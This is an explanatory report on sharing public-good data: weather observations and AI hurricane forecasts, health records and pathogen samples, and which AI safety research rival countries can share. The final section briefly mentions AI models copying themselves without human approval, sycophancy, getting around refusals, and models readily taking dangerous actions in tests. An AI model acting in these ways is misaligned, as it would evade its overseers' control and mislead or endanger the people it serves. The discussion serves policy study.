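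Researchers can also test the effect of adding observations where there are few. In ECMWF experiments that SOFF describes, extra ground and balloon readings cut forecast errors by over 30% in Africa and by as much as 20% in the Pacific islands. A balloon over the Pacific also improved forecasts far more than one over Europe, which already has plenty. The global weather record is therefore a summation good in which some contributions add more than others, and a rich country may improve its own forecasts more by paying for a station in Kiribati than for another one at home.

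These results are limited because such tests have to simulate readings from stations that do not exist. SOFF also has an interest in showing large benefits. The striking results are for short-range forecasts in the regions that would get the stations. They provide less evidence of how much a station in Chad would help a forecaster in Canada, which bears on whether the stations are a global public good. SOFF's steering committee has endorsed further experiments on forecasts of one to five days, on tropical cyclones and on AI forecasting.

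The World Bank, the WMO and the UK Met Office estimated in 2021 that meeting the GBON standard everywhere would be worth more than $5 billion a year. That figure depends on rough assumptions about the losses better forecasts would prevent. Even a tenth of it would be $500 million a year, more than three times the extra money SOFF is seeking, although that money would not fill every gap.

### How good are the AI forecasts?

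Hurricanes are a hard test for AI because a forecaster must predict both a storm's path and its strength. Large-scale winds steer a storm, and ERA5 represents them well. A storm's strength depends on processes near its core that are too small for ERA5's grid, so a model trained only on such data tends to predict storms that are too weak. Dacre (2026) found this pattern in storms outside the tropics, where AI models matched conventional ones on tracks but underestimated peak winds. ECMWF's AI model had the same fault with hurricanes in 2025. Its strength forecasts were worse than a simple historical average, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). ECMWF's developers have since added a correction, which *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes. In tests on the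 2025 storms, it reduced the error to about a third of its previous size.

Google DeepMind dealt with the problem by adding a second public dataset. It trained its WeatherNext Cyclones model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on IBTrACS, an archive where experts have recorded the position and strength of nearly 5,000 past storms. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that would normally take about a decade. The accompanying *Nature* paper, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, tested the model on storms from 2023 to 2025 and found a similar lead over the best operational models in predicting track, strength and size.

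The model also produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible futures for each storm instead of the usual 50. The larger set is more likely to include rare outcomes, such as a storm that suddenly strengthens before landfall.

Forecasting live storms is a stricter test than forecasting past ones, because nobody yet knows the outcome. By 6 September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts of storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were the most accurate of any publicly available model. They also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, Lowry reports. The model had beaten the center's track forecasts at most time ranges for two seasons in a row. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the center's, and a method that combines several models did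 better than both.

James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled these figures, and a James Franklin is also listed as a co-author of DeepMind's paper. The Atlantic part of the comparison includes only storms weaker than hurricanes, because the season's first hurricane did not form until October. That hurricane, Isaias, came ashore near Destin, Florida. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the Florida Panhandle from the start.

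One good forecast proves little by itself, but this one fits the model's record over two seasons. The model has a weakness that doesn't show up in its average errors. Its track forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, were the most accurate, but at first they changed far more from one update to the next than the official ones did. Human forecasters give up some accuracy for steadiness because local officials can't keep ordering and canceling evacuations every six hours.

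### A network that few governments pay for

The United States operates a large share of the world's weather satellites and balloon stations, but it has recently become a less reliable supplier of weather data. In March 2025 its National Weather Service, short of staff, suspended balloon launches in Omaha and Rapid City and cut launches from two a day to one at six other sites. In June the Defense Department gave a few days' notice that it would stop distributing its weather satellites' microwave readings, which let forecasters see the structure of a hurricane at night. Forecasters objected, and the department agreed to keep distributing the readings for the time being.

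The United States also owes the WMO 30.1 million Swiss francs (more than $36 million) in contributions for 2025 and 2026, according to *One Glimmer of Hope from COP31* (Pardikar, 2026). The WMO co-sponsors the global systems for observing the climate and the oceans. Cuts are threatening both systems during a record-breaking El Niño, the Pacific warming that disrupts rainfall around the world. India's rainfall this year has been 13% below normal.

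Countries at COP31, the UN climate conference of November 2026, agreed that this was a problem. UNFCCC's *Draft text on SBSTA 65 agenda item 3 Research and systematic observation* (2026) notes with concern the declining support for observing networks and the risk of concentrating them in a few countries and regions. It encourages developed countries to give more and SOFF to start supporting ocean observations, but it names no sums and obliges nobody to pay. Mathew Barlow, a climate scientist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Pardikar that maintaining existing networks rarely gets the attention that new technology does.

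SOFF was meant to spread the cost, but its own funding is narrow.

| Contributor | Pledged to SOFF by April 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Norway | 29.2 |
| Belgium | 21.4 |
| Netherlands | 20.5 |
| Ireland | 20.2 |
| Nordic Development Fund | 16.4 |
| United States | 13.3 |
| Six others | 31.5 |

The top five account for 71% of the total, and Norway has pledged more than twice as much as the United States. China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom are absent. Some of them support weather services through other funds, however, and the Chinese, German and British weather services advise SOFF countries. This pattern of pledges largely fits the free-rider argument.

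### Companies and free data

Companies make money from forecasts without paying for most of the instruments behind them. Energy traders were among the first to use AI weather models, because better forecasts of wind and sunshine help them predict electricity prices. Insurance Journal reports that ECMWF's commercial licensees in industries such as insurance, agriculture and media paid an average of about €36,000 a year for its data, which supplements what its member states pay. When a trader in Switzerland profits from the readings of a weather station in Chad, none of that money goes to the station.

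ECMWF has nonetheless moved further towards free data. On 1 October 2025 it opened its entire catalogue of real-time forecasts, which anyone may reuse for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they credit the centre (ECMWF, 2025). A subset at 25-kilometre resolution is free to download, and ECMWF planned to add 9-kilometre forecasts later in 2026, with a two-hour delay. Users who want the full volume, or want it faster, pay for delivery but no longer for the data. This split fits the economics, since forecasts are non-rival but the capacity to deliver large files is limited.

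Defenders of free access usually argue that governments fund observations so that people, including companies, will use them, and that a trader's use leaves just as much data for a flood forecaster. Zillman argues that the global observing system is a basic responsibility of governments, because the warnings it makes possible are themselves public goods. The Landsat figures also support free access, since the old price raised little money and deterred most potential users. Companies can give something back as well. DeepMind has released the code and weights of WeatherNext Cyclones, so a weather service that could never have trained such a model can now run it, if it has the staff and equipment.

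This answers the objection that companies are taking something they have no right to, but it does not fund the observing network. A company that depends on balloon readings has no duty to support the launches, and its profits do not add to the budget of the weather service that carries them out. If AI gets the credit for better forecasts, a finance ministry might even conclude that it needs fewer stations, although AI models would then have fewer observations to start from each day.

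ECMWF has partly protected itself against this. Its officials told Insurance Journal that free releases tend to attract paying customers, who want technical support and data in a form that suits them. ECMWF also reserves between a quarter and half of its supercomputing capacity, including chips for training AI models, for its member states. A government that stopped paying would still get the free forecasts but would lose access to this reserved capacity.

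## Why is health data harder to share than weather data?

Rainfall totals reveal nothing private, and a weather service that shares them gets better forecasts in return. Patient records and scans, however, can expose private details about the people they describe. Samples and genetic sequences of pathogens (viruses and other organisms that cause disease) reveal little about any patient, but the country that shares them may get nothing back and may even end up worse off.

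Health data and weather data are both non-rival but excludable. A tube of a patient's blood is rival, since every test uses some, but the DNA sequence read from it is not. A hospital controls its own records, and the country where an outbreak begins may have the only samples in the world for days or weeks.

| | Patient records and images | Pathogen samples and sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Who can withhold them | Hospitals, health systems, governments | The country or laboratory that finds the pathogen |
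| What the supplier risks by sharing | Exposed patients, lawsuits, lost trust | Travel bans, lost trade, no access to the resulting vaccine |
| What others lose if it refuses | Medical tools that work for more kinds of patient | Time at the start of an outbreak |

Sharing health data can lead other countries to impose travel bans, a risk that weather services don't face when they report a storm. In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa published the first sequences of the omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days dozens of governments had banned travellers from southern Africa.

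### How a nameless record leads back to a person

Before hospitals share records for research, they usually remove names, addresses and identity numbers. Someone with a second list that includes some of the details left in the records can sometimes put the names back, which is called re-identification. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, re-identified the records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. A state agency had released state employees' hospital records without names but with each person's birth date, sex and postal code. Sweeney bought the voter list for Weld's home city for $20. It gave the same details beside each name, and she found a single match.

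Some arithmetic shows why this works. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make about 58,400 combinations. If a postal area's 7,500 people are spread evenly over them, the chance that nobody else there shares a given person's combination is:

(1 − 1/58,400)^7,499 ≈ 0.88

Sweeney estimated from census data that these details single out 87% of Americans. The computer scientist Philippe Golle recalculated the figure in 2006 and got 63%.

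Hospitals can replace a birth date with a birth year, but some health data are identifying in themselves. A head scan shows the outline of a face, and Schwarz and colleagues reported in 2019 that face-recognition software matched the MRI scans of 70 out of 84 volunteers to their photographs. Hospitals can blur the face on a scan, but they can't do the same to a genome because the details that make it unique are often the ones researchers need. In 2013 Gymrek and colleagues inferred men's surnames from supposedly anonymous genomes by comparing the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son as surnames usually do, with records on public genealogy websites. Adding age and home state let them name nearly 50 people, including relatives of the men they had started with.

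These were demonstrations by researchers, and successful attacks on carefully prepared data are rare. In 2011, El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 known attempts. Only one had targeted health records prepared to the US legal standard, and it identified 2 of about 15,000 patients. But nobody can withdraw a dataset once it is online, and attackers' lists and software keep improving, so a patient's record that is safe today may not be safe in twenty years.

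Many health databases therefore use controlled access, under which only approved people can use the data, for approved purposes and on set terms. This makes the database a club good and means governments can argue over who gets access.

### Rules on sending health data abroad

The US government treats large collections of health data as a security risk if they reach certain countries. Its rule on bulk sensitive data took effect in April 2025. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks* lists six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule covers genomic data on more than 100 Americans and other health data on more than 10,000, even if the data are anonymised or encrypted. Above those thresholds, Americans may not give people or companies in the six countries access to genomic data,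 or sell them health records. Americans may still hire a Chinese contractor who handles health records, under strict security conditions.

The US government says it fears that hostile states will use personal data for blackmail and espionage, and will use AI to search it. The most vivid examples in the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) concern phones. Journalists bought location data from a broker and tracked devices around German bases that house American troops. That is good evidence for restricting the sale of location data, but it doesn't show that anyone has used genomic data collected for research to harm an American.

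The rule exempts work done under US government grants and contracts, including work on pandemics, and data that are already lawfully public. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, then imposed its own restrictions on much of the exempted grant and contract work. From 4 April 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in the six countries from using its controlled-access repositories. The University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred from NIH* (2025) reports that the ban covers 21 databases, including some on cancer and genetic variation, and halted projects that used them with collaborators in those countries. That October, NIH extended the restrictions to blood, tissue and other samples from Americans, according to Ropes & Gray's *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions*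 (2025).

Chinese scientists can still use fully open health databases, but they are now barred from those that control access to protect patients. Moving health data to controlled access for privacy therefore also puts it under nationality restrictions. NIH proposed such a move in December 2025, citing both privacy and security (Federal Register, 2025). Neuroscientists who objected argued that removing identities already protects participants well enough.

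China began restricting exports much earlier, and has required official approval to send human genetic material abroad since 1998. Under the latest rules, released on 11 November 2026, foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese genetic material in China or send it abroad, and joint research with them needs approval from the National Health Commission, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026).

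China's government also makes a security argument. Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026) reports that in 2025 customs officers broke up a ring that had smuggled out more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women. Such smuggling need not involve foreign researchers. *Statistic tells* (Song, Liu and Meng, 2025) describes an earlier case in which a smuggler sent pregnant women's blood to Hong Kong to find out the sex of the fetus.

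The 2023 version of China's rules excluded clinical records and medical images, which privacy law covers instead. Permits for work with genetic material fell from 5,382 in 2023 to 2,214 in 2024, and those for international projects fell from 3,853 to 1,871. Song and colleagues attribute the overall decline to the rules' narrower scope and the removal of duplicate permits. The decline is therefore weak evidence that scientists collaborated less.

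A draft provision from May 2026 proposed that researchers who want to publish genetic data abroad need only deposit them first with a state-run data centre in Beijing. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, welcomed this as a replacement for a procedure that can take one to two weeks. Nye and Sun, in *Beijing's Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data*, see it as a way to build up a national gene bank while Chinese scientists continue to use open American databases for free. Their concern about reciprocity is reasonable, because American scientists cannot get comparable data from China, although they lose none when a Chinese laboratory downloads from GenBank, the open US sequence archive.

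The European Union has focused on making health records easier to use within its borders. The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders to make records available for research, including the training of AI. Researchers will need a permit from a national body. They will analyse the data inside a secure computer system and may take out only anonymous results. The regulation forbids using the data to set insurance premiums or to advertise, and patients may opt out. Most of these duties start in March 2029, and countries outside the EU can apply to join the network from 2034.

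| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules keep out | Six named countries | All foreign parties without approval | Anyone without a permit |
| Main data covered | Bulk personal data, with the lowest threshold for genomes | Human genetic material and data | Most electronic health records |
| Main method | Bans and security conditions | Approval or reporting in advance | Analysis in a secure system |

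### Where medical AI gets its examples

The health data available to developers come from a few places. In a 2020 paper, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz examined studies that had trained medical AI on data from patients in identifiable parts of the United States. They found that 71% of these studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and that 34 states supplied none. Celi and colleagues reviewed clinical AI papers from around the world in 2022 and found that more than half of the datasets came from the United States or China.

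A model trained in one hospital can fail in another for reasons that have little to do with medicine. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two US institutions. It scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same institutions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but 0.82 on X-rays from a third hospital network. One of the original institutions had far more pneumonia patients than the other, and the researchers found that a model could identify almost without error which institution an X-ray came from, using only the image. The model could therefore raise its score by recognising the institution, but this did not help it detect pneumonia on X-rays from elsewhere.

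Conditions in a clinic matter too. When Google tested a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thailand, nurses often had to photograph patients' eyes in rooms that were not dark enough. Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that the system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to judge, and that some patients had to travel to another clinic as a result. More eye photographs from well-equipped hospitals would not have solved this problem.

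Genetic tests have a similar problem. In 2019, Martin and colleagues examined scores that predict traits from DNA, which researchers had derived mostly from people of European descent. They found that the scores were about 4.5 times less accurate for people of African descent. Data from underrepresented places are therefore worth more to a developer than additional data from Boston, just as a weather balloon over the Pacific is worth more to a forecaster than another one over Europe.

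### Training a model without moving the records

Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together while each keeps its own records. A coordinating server sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records, which changes the model's internal numbers, and sends back only the changed numbers. The server averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends out the result for another round of training. This repeats until the model stops improving.

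A single number is enough to show how the averaging works. Suppose two hospitals want to know what share of patients with a certain tumour respond to a drug. The first has 900 such patients and estimates 0.80. The second has 100 and estimates 0.50. The server calculates:

(900 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.50) / 1,000 = 0.77

The hospitals would have got the same answer by pooling all 1,000 records. With a neural network, the match is only approximate, because each hospital's copy adjusts to its own patients between rounds. Even in this example, if the second hospital's patients really do respond less often, the estimate of 0.77 is close to right for the first hospital but badly wrong for the second.

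In a 2020 test on brain scans from ten institutions, Sheller and colleagues found that federated training achieved 99% of the quality of training on pooled data. In the best-known large study, from 2022, Pati and colleagues used it to train a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare and deadly brain tumour, on scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. The model was 33% better than one trained on 231 public cases at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons try to remove, and 23% better at outlining the whole tumour. Much of that gain must come from having 27 times as many patients, but the hospitals would probably never have agreed to put all those scans in one place.

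In a competition reported in 2025, Zenk and colleagues sent tumour-outlining programs to 32 institutions and tested them on scans that stayed there. The programs did well on average but failed badly in some cases, and a test at one or two hospitals might have missed those failures. Also in 2025, a group of leading US cancer centres opened a shared federated platform, so the method is moving from single studies to routine use.

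Keeping the records at home does not keep everything in them secret. In the example, the first hospital knows its own estimate and the average, so it can work out the other hospital's:

(1,000 × 0.77 − 900 × 0.80) / 100 = 0.50

That harms nobody, since it describes 100 people together. But if the second hospital adds one patient and the first repeats the calculation, the first hospital can tell from the change whether that patient responded to the drug. Attacks on real models can reveal much more. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in 2019 that someone who sees a model's updates can sometimes reconstruct the training images almost exactly. Hatamizadeh and colleagues later found that earlier attacks of this kind were impractical under realistic hospital conditions, but they also designed one that worked.

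Hospitals have two main defences. They can add random numbers to their updates that cancel out in the total, so the server sees only the sum. This achieves nothing with two hospitals, as the calculation above shows, but with seventy it hides each hospital's update well. They can also use differential privacy, which adds noise that does not cancel out and so limits what anyone can learn about a single patient. This noise makes the model less accurate, and the loss is greatest for small hospitals and rare diseases, where collaboration would help most.

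### Indonesia withholds its virus

The main dispute over sharing pathogens has been about who gets the medicine. For decades, countries sent flu samples for free to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. By early 2007, Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a trial vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia expected that it would be unable to afford such a vaccine or would be among the last to receive it, so it stopped sending samples.

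Critics accused Indonesia of endangering everyone, including its own people, because nobody could track how the virus was changing without new samples. But Indonesia's fear of being left without vaccines was reasonable. When another flu strain caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine.

WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, an agreement based on benefit-sharing, which gives those who supply data or samples a share in what others make from them. Companies that use WHO's flu network together pay $28 million a year towards preparedness. Vaccine makers also sign contracts promising WHO part of their output in a flu pandemic. No flu pandemic has happened since, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver. The framework covers only flu, and its contracts apply to physical samples, although a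 laboratory can now build a vaccine from a downloaded genetic sequence.

### GISAID and its critics

Indonesia's protest also helped make the case for GISAID, a database that opened in 2008 for flu sequences and later became the main one for COVID-19. Access is free, but users must register under their own names and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and share the data only with other registered users. GenBank has none of these requirements, so anyone can download its data anonymously and use or republish it freely.

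GISAID's terms address the fear that a laboratory in Dakar, for example, will post a sequence and a better-equipped one in Boston will publish the analysis first. Many laboratories that were reluctant to use open archives shared through GISAID, which collected millions of COVID-19 sequences. This suggests that modest conditions on data use can increase sharing, although governments were also under great pressure to share at the time.

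The same terms give power to whoever runs GISAID, because they can decide that a user has broken them. In 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter calling for COVID-19 sequences to go into fully open databases. In March 2023 a group of researchers found that Chinese scientists had uploaded to GISAID sequences from the Wuhan market where many early COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped. When the group analysed them, GISAID temporarily suspended the researchers' access, alleging that they had broken its terms, which they denied. A month later *Science* published an investigation of GISAID's founder, Peter Bogner, and its opaque management. Scientists described losing access without a clear explanation, and several suspected that a GISAID official they had dealt with by phone and email was Bogner under another name. GISAID rejected the accusations.

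These complaints concern how one organisation is run more than registration itself. Pathoplexus, a database that scientists launched in 2024, lets laboratories restrict use of their sequences for up to a year, after which the data become fully open.

### The missing annex

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but postponed its hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries can sign the agreement only after members adopt the annex, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). Under a target already in the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests as they make them during a pandemic, at least half of that free.

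The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and have another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the proposals they have been debating since July. Under the Africa Group's "federated model", countries would keep control of the pathogen samples and raw data they supply, and users would accept binding terms before getting access. The European Union's "hybrid model" would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different levels of access. Both plans include contracts with manufacturers and a permanent label that links each sample to the sequences made from it. They differ on how open the databases should be and when a user's obligations begin.

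Neither side had conceded by autumn. Almost every regional group that spoke at the start of the September round wanted binding contracts with companies (Cullinan (2026), *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had just warned that polarisation over access could derail the whole agreement (Cullinan (2026), *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, found the September talks calm and saw some convergence, but countries were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. The next round ended on 13 November without a finished text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the goal.

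### Does benefit-sharing slow science?

Speed matters most in the first weeks of an outbreak. Chinese scientists' sequence of the COVID-19 virus appeared online on 10–11 January 2020, and the US company Moderna had settled on its vaccine's design by 13 January, without anyone having to sign a contract first. An outbreak that doubles every week grows sixteenfold in four weeks, so even a month of negotiation could do great harm.

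Legal uncertainty can cause such delays unintentionally. In early 2016, foreign researchers complained that they could not get enough Zika virus samples from Brazil, where the law on genetic resources left it unclear what scientists could send abroad. Buder reports that the EU and other rich countries fear that contracts covering every user from the earliest stage of research would burden small companies and push scientists to get their data elsewhere.

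Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, adds that withholding sequences gives poor countries less power than they hope. Because viruses spread, a company that can't get a sequence from one country may get it from another. The country where an outbreak starts has real bargaining power only while it is the sole source, which is when delay does the most harm. Love, who heads the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, would exempt research and impose the duty to share when a company applies to sell a pandemic product. Regulators could then demand a share for other countries without proving whose sequence the company had used.

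Supporters of strict terms answer that open access has drawbacks too. Legal experts quoted in *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model* (Muhoozi, 2026) argue that anonymous access to sequences would make users hard to trace and their promises hard to enforce. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports three speeches from the November meeting. Pakistan said, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back." Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience". Indonesia, speaking for a cross-regional group of mostly developing countries, said that no country wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

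Indonesia's case shows that a country will withhold samples if it thinks the bargain is unfair, but it is one case, and most countries kept sending theirs. Brazil's shows that badly designed rules slow research. GISAID's growth suggests that scientists will accept registration, and the flu framework shows that companies will sign contracts before an emergency. Together, these examples favour quick access for researchers who give their names, with the costly obligations falling on companies that sell a product. The weakness of Love's version is that the governments with the most power over sales are those with the largest markets, and they would have to use that power for poorer countries just when their own voters wanted the vaccine. Contracts signed in advance with WHO would give poorer countries a claim that does not depend on goodwill at that moment.

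Benefit-sharing that promises countries vaccines will not remove every reason to keep health data secret. South Africa's losses in 2021 came from travel bans, and a share of the next vaccine would not have brought tourists back.

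## Which parts of AI safety research can rival countries share?

Publishing AI safety research, unlike publishing rainfall readings, might strengthen another country's army, because a method that makes a model more dependable can also make it more useful, and some tests for dangerous abilities draw on military secrets. But an AI accident in one country could harm others, so each country also has an interest in its rivals' AI being safe.

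Scientists in rival countries already work together. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers had no foreign co-author (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). Governments have done less, but in 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

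### Nuclear locks and test explosions

In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union, its main Cold War enemy. A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. The locks made an unauthorised explosion less likely, which was good for Americans too, without making Soviet weapons more powerful. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how American warheads worked.

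Such locks later proved harder to share. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the US government had considered offering them to Pakistan after the September 2001 attacks but decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might hide a switch for disabling their weapons.

The superpowers also worked together on ways to check each other's nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but for years the United States did not ratify it, partly because American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The two sides also disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. One method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed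 the cable as it spread, and the scientists used the rate at which the cable shortened to estimate the explosion's power, which they could compare with seismic readings. In 1990 the two governments agreed on inspection rules, and the treaty came into force.

In both cases, the rival learned little about how to build a better bomb. The closest AI equivalent of the lock is probably a method that stops a model from copying itself without human approval. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a country could share such a method if doing so gave away no commercial or military secrets. The equivalent of the experiment would be a joint trial of ways to check how much computing power a developer has used. But the two countries took 16 years after the test treaty to agree on inspection rules, and the joint experiment needed two leaders, Reagan and Gorbachev, who wanted arms control to work.

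### Four areas and four risks

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of safety research in which countries already cooperate or experts have urged them to. These are verification (checking claims about an AI system or the computers used to train or run it), protocols (written procedures and good practice), infrastructure (shared computers and software for safety research) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves).

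For each area, they ask whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. The first risk differs from the second because a discovery that improves everyone's models leaves the ranking of countries unchanged. A government may still object, because the new ability is dangerous or because it wanted to be the only one to have it.

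| Area | Example | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances a rival's capabilities | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | A common definition of an "AI incident" | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
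| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are best suited to sharing because they consist mostly of what all parties already know. Two countries can agree on which accidents developers should report without explaining how their own models work. They can even agree on standards for protecting a model's weights while each keeps its own defences secret. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have used standards bodies to favour their own products.

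Verification is well suited to sharing between rival countries because it confirms a claim that someone has already made. An evaluator might try to find out what data a developer used, whereas a verifier checks whether the developer trained a given model on a given dataset. The parties can also choose in advance what to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. Good technical design did not stop the United States from leaving the treaty in 2020 or Russia from leaving in 2021.

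The remaining risks of verification come from building and using the tools. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also see how its owner guards it. A country that helps write the checking software could hide a flaw in it, like the hidden switch Pakistan feared, and later use that flaw to fake compliance. The proposed defence is to develop the software in public and pay outsiders to find flaws.

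A shared computing cluster is riskier because it can train a dangerous model as easily as a safe one, although the partners might notice if one of them did this. Software for testing models is much less risky to share. The UK's AI safety institute has published its testing platform, Inspect, for anyone to use.

Evaluations vary just as much in how safe they are to share. A test for biased answers gives away little, but a good test for cyberattack skills requires expert knowledge of cyberattacks, which the test could reveal. Testers also try to draw out a model's best performance. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions raised one model's accuracy from 18% to 79%. That technique is useful both for testing for dangerous abilities and for building more capable models.

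The ratings are expert judgements and deliberately leave out the benefits of cooperation. A government that looked only at the risks might share nothing but common knowledge. But cooperating on protocols could do a lot of good if many developers aren't using existing methods. Verification would let rival governments check one another, as the scientists at Venice wanted.

### Why safety research can make models more capable

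The standard example of overlap between safety and capability research is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score. If answers A and B score *a* and *b*, the reward model's predicted chance that a person will prefer A is:

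P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, it predicts that 73% of people would choose A. Training then adjusts the main model so that its answers get higher scores.

Safety researchers helped develop RLHF to make AI systems pursue goals that are easy for people to recognise but hard to write down as rules. It also made chatbots far more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. RLHF probably taught the small model few new facts, but it made the model much better at doing what users asked. A government that shared such a method to make a rival's models safer would also give the rival a better product.

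Conversely, Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures may need advanced capabilities to work. For instance, a model that checks another model's computer code has to understand the code.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely models' scores on safety benchmarks follow their general capability. They used principal component analysis to combine the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into the single score that best captured the differences between models. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on it with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

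| Benchmark or measure | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks for getting around its refusals | −31% |
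| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology part | It lacks knowledge useful for making biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks measured largely the same thing as those tests. Developers could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

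This evidence is of limited use in deciding what countries can safely share. It shows that more capable models score higher on ETHICS, but not that a technique for raising ETHICS scores would make a model more capable. To test that, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the technique and compare the two versions' general abilities. The evidence is more useful for deciding which research to fund jointly. Scores on TruthfulQA will probably rise anyway as models improve, but sycophancy got worse in more capable models, so it needs research of its own.

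Later studies support the distinction Ren and colleagues cautiously drew between what a model knows and what it tends to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity. A model's safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 (where 1 is perfect) with its position on a popular ranking of chatbots. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top for quality but was among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet also ranked high and was much safer than most.

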